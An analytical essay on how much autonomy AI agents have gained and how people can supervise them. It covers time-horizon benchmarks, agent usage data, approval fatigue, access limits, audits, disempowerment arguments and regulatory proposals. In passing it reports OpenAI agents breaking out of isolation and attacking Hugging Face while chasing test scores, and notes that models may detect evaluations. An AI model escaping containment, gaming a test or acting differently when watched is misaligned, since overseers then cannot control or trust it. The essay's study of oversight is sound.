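When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%. A model with a twelve-hour horizon reaches 80% on tasks of three hours, 90% on tasks of 80 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. Someone deciding whether to skip review will often care more about the seven-minute figure than the twelve-hour one. METR's measured horizons at 50% and 80% success also differ by a large factor, which Metavert says stays roughly constant as models improve.

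A steady doubling of AI time horizons can hide large differences in how much the models are improving. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

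The estimates for the best models are also very uncertain. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit, and METR's 95% interval for it runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its suite and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. At that rate, a model that seemed to pass half of these tasks would actually have passed at most 42%.

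In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. Many of his criticisms come from METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, few of them penalize mistakes, and none involves dealing with anyone else. I think he goes too far, since models have progressed from 30-second tasks to tasks of several hours and are clearly more able to work alone. But he is right that the tasks leave out much of what makes delegation risky.

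METR has tried to fill some of these gaps with its latest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that takes judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

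### Agents at work inside OpenAI

In the November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often agents complete the tasks its own researchers give them. The estimate is 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

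These agents are improving quickly, but they do worse than METR's figures suggest. In METR's tests, Opus 4.6 completed half of the tasks that take people twelve hours. OpenAI's agents, which used newer models, completed slightly less than half of tasks about a quarter as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's results imply that they would reach 80% on tasks 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

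Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a company's own experts may do the same job up to ten times faster, so it counts as a shorter task. Real requests can also be vague or impossible. Researchers choose what to delegate, and if they hand over harder work as the models improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

OpenAI's agents now run for more hours in total than its researchers work. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human labour in mid-August, up from less than one before June. Some of this work was supervised. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

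### How often users let agents act unreviewed

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies how much freedom people give agents, whereas METR and OpenAI measure what agents can finish. It uses records of Claude Code up to early 2026. One measure is how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

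The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. This suggests that, besides getting better models, users were learning to trust the agent with more or finding more ambitious work for it. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. That may be true, but users could still be right to check on a model that can finish a task.

Users also approved fewer actions one by one as they gained experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking each action in advance and started watching for trouble. Some may have grown tired of clicking "approve", and Anthropic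 says this clicking makes people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Claude Code often stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. Asking gives users a say in a decision, but which decisions they hear about depends on the agent.

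Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, to see what agents do beyond Claude Code. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the actions, though not necessarily by approving them. That share was 87% for very simple work and 67% for complex work. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

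Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test a change and undo it, so the sample is weaker evidence about agents in medicine or finance. It covers only one company's models, and an AI classified the actions. Anthropic also saw each action in isolation, so it couldn't tell whether a series of harmless steps added up to something harmful. Sometimes it couldn't tell whether an action was real. For example, one agent ordered a financial trade that may have been part of a simulation.

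### One researcher and a proof of 13 million lines

The most ambitious projects involve far more delegation than these averages. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, but his 129-page proof relied on other published work and skipped steps that an expert could fill in. The agents had to write out every step in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the logic.

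Mathematicians had expected the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the AI agents' run began on 7 August and took about eleven days. The agents wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems.

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, tested whether Claude could make progress on the theorem. The agents decided for themselves which statements to work on and how to prove them. Anthropic says the only mathematical input from people was occasional high-level instructions from Peng, such as a message that one topic sounded like a high priority.

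The agents did nearly all the mathematics, but people moved them to a different platform, and that decision probably mattered more than any of these messages. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the switch to Prove2Me, which Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. It maps which statements depend on which others, so an agent can find an unproved piece that is ready to work on.

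In a second run by Anthropic, 1,000 agents proved the theorem in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them (Martin 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One agent assigned work to the other 999. A program checked every command and file edit before it ran, as a person does when Claude Code asks for approval.

But people had planned a good deal of the second run in advance. They gave the agents 60 statements to prove, the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also supplied definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 results that the earlier project had proved. The run is good evidence that agents can organise a huge job for more than a day, but weaker evidence that they could have planned it from scratch.

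Mathematics is also unusually easy to delegate. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and another program confirmed that the agents in the first run had proved the right theorem. Peng therefore did not have to read 13 million lines or rely on the agents' assessment of their own work.

### Work without an automatic check

Few offices have anything like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two models are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the benchmarks did not show a difference that mattered in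 practice.

In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious weakness in an agent that works alone, because it has to decide when its work is good enough to stop. A person may be able to correct an 82% result quickly, but must first notice what is wrong with it.

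The results depend on the standards of Epoch, one small organisation, and the models may still be useful there. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects a contractor to. Employers give contractors plenty of work and usually have someone check it.

METR found similar limits in an open-ended contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR let six AI models work on the problem alone, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain took around $2,500 of human work, and that even the best AI was no longer cheaper than people once the budget reached about $3,300.

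The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. Newer models may do better. Lack of originality can't fully explain such results, since Anthropic notes that AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, another famous problem, has produced new mathematics. Models seem to do best when they can quickly and reliably check whether an idea works.

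### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Some had driven into the construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its taxis kept running on city streets.

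A car that drives round a police roadblock without hitting anything does not add to the number of injury crashes, so Waymo's safety figures could not have shown this problem, even if they are right. It was still a failure of human control, because the officers were trying to stop traffic and the car did not respond as they intended. The state and the company still had another kind of control, because they could take every Waymo car off the freeway within days.

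OpenAI also withdrew some autonomy after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It temporarily shut down a service that its models used during training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Both responses limited where the systems could act but left them free to decide how to act within those limits.

### Which kinds of autonomy have grown

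AI systems have gained the most autonomy over how to do a task. In July 2026, an agent called Claude Tag was responsible for 65% of the product code changes that the Claude Code team adopted, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). The Fermat agents chose their own methods for thousands of intermediate proofs. People have left far more of these decisions to AI than Karnofsky expected, at least where they can test the result.

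Some AI agents can now also decide when to start work. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, can watch a team's messages and start on a problem without being asked, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. Cognition's Silas Alberti expects 90% of agent sessions to start this way within a year or two, though he may be optimistic because he is describing his own product. An agent that looks for problems chooses some of its own tasks, even if a person has told it what counts as a problem.

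Agents can also keep working for longer, though most stretches of work in Claude Code lasted under a minute. The second Fermat run lasted more than a day. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that each have a clear task and work on their own schedule, while people set the goals and review the output.

There is much less evidence that people have handed over the larger goals. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning was only a very small part of what its agents wrote. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's use of AI and found that human researchers remained in control there too. Much of the speed-up in development came from researchers using AI as an assistant,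 although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

However, the amount of text an agent writes is a poor measure of its influence over goals. An agent can write thousands of lines of code for one experiment and then recommend the next in a single sentence. None of these companies has published how often researchers accept such recommendations.

Developers have not deliberately given any of these systems a purpose of its own, and even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says should work under human supervision.

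## Whether people can supervise AI that acts on its own

An agent that chooses its own methods is under human control only while someone can notice that it is going wrong and stop it in time. The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve each action before the agent takes it, but this is so tedious that people soon stop doing it properly.

### Approving every step

Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI that he soon tired of approving Claude Code's commands one by one. A rough calculation shows why even a careful user might stop checking them properly.

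Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who studies each request for 30 seconds spends 100 minutes a day and sees one harmful request in a five-day week. Glancing at each request for two seconds instead saves more than an hour and a half a day, and clicking "approve" is still right 999 times out of 1,000, so nothing in the user's daily experience shows that glancing is a mistake.

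In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe two extremes. People could approve every action an AI takes, or they could leave all safety decisions to the AI while it runs and trust that its training had made it safe. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lee recommend methods between these extremes.

### Limits, copies and second chances

Claude Code could open only the folder it was working in, so Lee could let it edit files there without reading each request. Some other coding agents run each job on a separate virtual computer in the cloud. Both designs follow the principle of least privilege, under which people and programs get access only to what their work requires.

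Lee thinks this principle suits AI better than it suits people. Strict limits get in the way of an employee who does many jobs in a week. But a company can make a fresh copy of an agent for each job and give it only the files that job needs, which usually include no real customer data. The user judges one finished piece of work instead of hundreds of steps, and if it is bad, deletes that copy and tries again with different instructions.

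Narayanan and Kapoor also want designers to make actions reversible where possible. Programmers already keep every earlier version of their code, and many companies release an update to 1% of users first. If a program has a million users and a fault affects one in 100, the trial release harms about 100 people rather than 10,000. A payment or an email is harder to reverse. Since Anthropic judged that under 1% of the agent actions it sampled looked irreversible, a company might reasonably require human approval only for those.

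Audits test a system before release and periodically afterwards. Monitoring tracks the system while it runs and alerts a person when the system does something unexpected. The essay adds methods from safety engineering, such as automatic cut-offs and backup components, and from AI research, such as training agents to refer uncertain or risky decisions to a person.

| Practice | What people do | What has to be true |
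|---|---|---|
| Access limited to the task | Set the limits | The limits hold |
| A separate copy for each job | Judge the finished work | They can tell good work from bad |
| Reversible actions | Undo mistakes | They notice in time |
| Audits | Test the system at intervals | It behaves the same between tests |
| Monitoring | Respond to alarms | The monitor recognises the problem |
| Proposal, review and execution | Approve or reject a plan | They understand the plan |

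No single practice has to be perfect. If three independent checks each miss one fault in ten, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if the three checkers are copies of the same AI and all miss the same faults, one in ten still gets through. Audits are also less reliable for models that can detect signs of being tested.

One of Lee's readers objected that limiting an AI's access works only if the AI cannot break through the limits, and requiring human approval works only if it cannot talk people into approving its plans. OpenAI's agents did break through such limits in July 2026, when they got out of their supposed isolation. Lee's general answer is that organisations have always employed people who might lie or put themselves first, and have developed ways to limit the damage. Those methods work partly because a dishonest employee is seldom much cleverer than everyone who checks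 the accounts.

### Splitting big decisions into three

When the stakes are high, Lee expects organisations to keep reviewing written proposals before anyone acts on them. A medical researcher sends a study plan to funders, colleagues and an ethics board before recruiting patients. A lawyer may show an important motion to colleagues and then to the client before filing it. Lee thinks AI will write more of these proposals and help people review them, but he doesn't think the people who sign them will accept the excuse that a plan is too sophisticated for them to understand.

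Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking what it did. They compare the change to industrialisation, after which many factory workers monitored machines instead of making things by hand. They also expect a constant temptation to let AI systems pass work to each other without a person in between, though they think the resulting errors will limit this.

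### The assumption about ability

Most of these practices require people to recognise a bad result, a strange pattern or a flawed plan. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, writing that control is much easier if AI systems "will not be meaningfully more capable than humans acting with AI assistance".

They believe this because they think people's most important limitation is speed, which matters in chess but in few other tasks. Where speed matters, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people control the rest. They also argue that in many other fields, so much depends on chance that trained people are already close to the best possible performance.

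On this basis, the 2025 essay predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, argues that comparing AI with people who use AI settles the question by definition, because every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people. It also rejects the idea that speed is the main difference. It says human slowness was not the reason predictions of protein structures were stuck at about 40% accuracy until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

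The complaint about definitions matters for supervision because someone who accepts everything an AI recommends will do exactly as well as the AI, but isn't supervising it. A supervisor has to be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

### Forecasting: a tie so far

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a draw.

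| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as this summer's would appear about 94% of the time by chance. The best individuals were still people, who took the top four places in a combined ranking but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

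Other comparisons found AI level with top human forecasters or slightly ahead. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done since. In September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *AI is Not Normal Technology* had cited a projection that AI would reach parity in mid-2027.

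A tie is consistent with a prediction that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor should expect one if people are already near the limit of possible accuracy, because AI would catch up and then stop improving. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say the limit can move as polling and other data improve, but that a trained team with simple tools can get close to it. If the bots pull clearly ahead over the next few seasons, that explanation will be hard to defend.

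These contests also mostly test a different skill from the one a supervisor needs. Someone reviewing a proposal has to make a conditional forecast about what will happen if the organisation goes ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year ago, and that experts think it is still behind the top superforecasters. For now, the best people probably have an advantage in the kind of forecasting that review requires. The same weakness makes AI less useful as an assistant to the reviewer.

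In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company says an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He thinks the open question is how much human supervision such systems still need.

### Persuasion: ahead in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's persuasiveness with that of ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, then rated it again. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, while AI moved it by about 13.

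In another experiment, canvassers from a fundraising firm and an AI each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by just under 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

AI clearly won at persuasion here, but the prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interest, and giving away £1 is not much of a sacrifice. Discussing an earlier test with a £20 bonus, Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the prediction is already failing, and cites suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Those deaths show how serious the danger could be, but not whether AI is more persuasive than a trained human. The prediction therefore remains largely untested, and researchers can ethically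 try to talk people into a real loss only on a small scale.

AI's advantage also depends on getting people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after one openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI is persuading people on this scale outside experiments.

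A person who reviews an AI's proposals differs from a voter because reading the AI's arguments is part of the job. The effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured also faded, from about 13 points to 2 over five to ten months, but this would not help a reviewer who had already approved a proposal. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

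Part of the AI's advantage is easy to remove. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 50 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An organisation could require short proposals, give reviewers time, and have someone else check the facts. The AI was also persuasive because the researchers had told it to be. A company could tell its systems to present the case against a plan as well as the case for it.

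### Reviewers with twice the work

He and colleagues studied code review under pressure at the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers and about 196,000 proposed code changes. The average developer went from 21 changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of the changes.

The number of changes per reviewer also doubled. Approvals without comment roughly doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, so visible scrutiny hardly increased.

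Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. They also did not seem to be quietly repairing the AI's work, since they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures are rough, and neither shows that reviewers could still catch a rare and serious fault.

Other programmers report a similar load. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 78% said more code changes needed review after AI-written ones became common in their projects.

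Reviewers may also understand less of what they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he "barely" looks "at raw code anymore". It also cites randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new code library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average. Lisanne Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they no longer practise seems to apply to programmers as well as pilots.

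Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the reviewers:

1. Independent auditors choose an important experiment or change to an AI system.
2. The people responsible explain, without help from AI, how it works and what they concluded from it. They don't have to explain things about AI models that nobody in the field understands.
3. If they can't, they stop work on it, and on any release that depends on it, until they can.
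4. A team that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything.

Because auditors test only a sample, their work need not grow as fast as the AI's output. Knowing they might be audited could also make people more careful with everything else. The authors cite an experiment in which people checked automated advice more thoroughly when they felt accountable for their decisions. But they know of no published scheme for leading AI companies that makes continued development depend on such a test. Under one, a company racing its rivals would have to accept delays whenever its staff failed the test.

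### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year trial in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Unlike the reviewers at the software company, Utah's doctors are supposed to check less and less, following a published plan. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor must approve each prescription before it goes out for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor reviews at least 10% of the prescriptions once a month.

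The trial combines several of the practices that Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The AI can choose from only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the AI may not treat severe acne or pregnant patients. The company must report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours and disclose how often the doctors agree with the AI. The company's medical adviser told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients who don't improve move to a human clinician.

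Suppose an AI gives one patient in 100 the wrong prescription and doctors recognise every error they see. The chance that the first 100 patients include no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so a first stage without errors would be weak evidence that the AI is reliable. Over 500 patients, the chance of no errors falls below 1%. Once doctors check only a tenth of the prescriptions, each error has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. But if the AI makes the same error 22 times, there is about a 90% chance that a doctor sees it at least once.

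Sampling is therefore good at finding repeated faults but unlikely to stop a single one. That is acceptable when AI prescribes a cream that might irritate the skin, but it would be a poor way to supervise prescriptions for a drug that could kill someone with one wrong dose. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standard required to prescribe without a doctor.

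Utah has two other health trials in which companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This is a better safeguard than a count of patients, provided the regulators look at the results before they sign.

### Losing influence to obedient systems

All these practices supervise one system or one organisation at a time. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a danger that such supervision could miss. Their argument goes roughly like this:

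1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences.
2. AI will take over more and more of these roles as it becomes cheaper and better than people.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people lose ways of putting pressure on them, such as going on strike.
4. Losses in one area spread to the others, because wealth buys political influence and governments set the rules of the economy.
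5. People could therefore lose their influence permanently, even if no AI ever disobeyed its operator or tried to take power.

A bank's AI might lend where the bank tells it to, a news site's AI might write what keeps readers on the page, and a ministry's AI might cut spending as the minister asked. An auditor would find that each system was following instructions. Yet a town with few profitable businesses, little news coverage and no important votes might lose its loans, reporters and clinic without anyone having decided to abandon it.

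The idea that governments listen to people they need is familiar from studies of oil-rich states, where rulers who can live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and often give them less say. AI could similarly make many more governments and companies independent of ordinary people. The argument is weaker on when people would lose influence and whether the loss would be permanent. People would still be voters and owners for much of the process, and could change course if they saw where it was leading.

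The best reply is that people can give up work without giving up authority. Shareholders don't run the company they own, and pensioners no longer work, but both still have votes. One of Lee's readers argued that responsibility will always ultimately rest with a human unless AI agents get property rights, which he doubts voters would ever support. Lee rejects the idea that delegating routine work gradually leads to an AI takeover. Obedient AI might even strengthen people's position, since it could help citizens understand a budget that only specialists can follow today.

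This reply shows that people don't have to lose their influence, but legal authority protects them only if they use it. Pensioners have political weight in countries that also need younger voters to work and pay taxes, and nobody knows how well their rights would last in a country that needed neither. The reviewers at the software company always had the right to reject a change, but they commented on a shrinking share of changes.

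If a board has approved every AI proposal for five years, the proposals may have been excellent, or the board may have stopped reading them. The minutes would look the same either way. One way to find out would be to slip in a bad proposal on purpose, as airports add images of weapons to X-ray screens to test their staff.

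## Proposals to keep AI tool-like by rule

Some people accept that companies and governments will keep giving AI more autonomy because it benefits them, and that human supervisors will struggle to keep up. They conclude that AI will remain a tool only if the law requires it, and they see the commercial value of agents as the main reason to have such rules.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

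The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the worst dangers come from combining three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (doing many kinds of work) and intelligence (doing that work well). Some AI systems lack at least one of these. AlphaFold is superb at one problem in biology and can do nothing else. A driverless taxi acts by itself, but it only drives. The first version of ChatGPT could discuss almost anything, but it left people to act on what it wrote.

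Aguirre would let companies build systems that lack one of the three properties, or in which they can reliably limit one. He wants nobody to build a system that matches or exceeds top human experts on all three, at least until people know how to do it safely. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI", using the term more broadly than Karnofsky does, because he includes narrow agents that people can control. When he wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. Agents have since run for more than a day without a person steering them, so his rule would now come much closer to restricting products already on sale.

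He doesn't think obedience would make a superhuman AI safe. He imagines a chief executive whose whole staff works at 100 times her speed. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human expert, would be even harder to direct, and he compares a person in charge of it to a fern in charge of General Motors. Unlike a fern, developers can retrain the system, but they would have little time to notice what needed correcting in one that fast.

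### Limits on chips and liability for harm

Aguirre's plan begins with computing power, because governments can count it. He wants them to cap both the computation used to train a model and the speed at which it runs. Training a leading model in early 2025 took roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on specialised chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce those chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips.

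The chips could help enforce the caps. Each would hold a secret key for signing messages, and could run only a set number of operations before it needed new permission. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the station that sent the request.

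Aguirre admits that a fixed cap would weaken over time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable AI, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁴ in five years, because 2.5⁵ is roughly 98. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and as chips got faster, the rules would apply to smaller and smaller groups of chips.

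Because new regulation takes years, Aguirre also wants to change who pays for accidents. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful, and some individuals could face criminal charges. Developers of more limited systems would usually pay only if they were at fault. A company selling a general agent could reduce its legal risk by restricting the agent to bookkeeping. Liability is a weaker deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the company owns.

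### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed from the start without autonomy. It explains and predicts but has no goals in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another weighs those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Karnofsky's tool searches for the action that scores best on some measure and recommends it, whereas a Scientist AI only estimates probabilities. Asked about a new drug, it might estimate a 30% chance of liver damage, and its developers would train it to get such numbers right whether or not anyone liked them. This avoids the danger that a powerful search for the best plan will turn up a harmful one. But a user could ask about thousands of possible actions and pick the most promising, which would recreate Karnofsky's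 tool. Turning that into an agent takes little more work.

Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the system to check agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over its theories:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose a coding agent is about to delete some old files. A checker gives 95% weight to the theory that backups exist, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%, and 5% to the theory that these are the only copies, in which case the chance is 40%. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so a checker with a 1% limit blocks the deletion. If it used only the most likely theory, it would allow the deletion. A busy agent would need a much lower limit, because 1,000 actions a day with a 0.9% risk each would cause about nine harmful results a day.

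A checker with no goals has no reason to help an agent deceive people, unlike a second copy of the same agent. But its estimates can only be as good as the theories it has generated, and its developers would still have to show that training had not accidentally given it goals. If it worked well, companies could stop asking people to approve each action, so a Scientist AI might lead to more autonomous agents, though people could still direct them.

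The 2025 paper is a research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit called LawZero that June to carry it out. In a 2024 paper, he and others tested a related checker on a toy gambling problem in which some choices set off an explosion. Judging a coding agent's plans is much harder because nobody can list all the ways they might go wrong.

### What "fully autonomous" means

Several papers in 2025 argued against fully autonomous AI, but they defined it differently. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, applies the term to systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits their developers set in advance. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the risk to people rises as people give up more control.

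Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use a three-level scale of autonomy in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. A first-level system achieves objectives that people set, and a second-level system also adapts to changes around it. A third-level system can develop its own objectives, and it counts as fully autonomous if it does so without responsible human oversight. They do not object to autonomous AI below the third level.

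A coding agent with broad permissions could come close to Mitchell's definition but fall well short of Adewumi's, because its user still set every goal. A law based on Mitchell's definition might restrict a popular product, while one based on Adewumi's might restrict nothing that any company acknowledges building. Adewumi and colleagues also write that autonomous weapons at the second level are enough to threaten humanity's existence if nobody oversees them responsibly. By their account, a ban that began at the third level would not cover this danger.

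### The American bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban AI that beats people at most mental work, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

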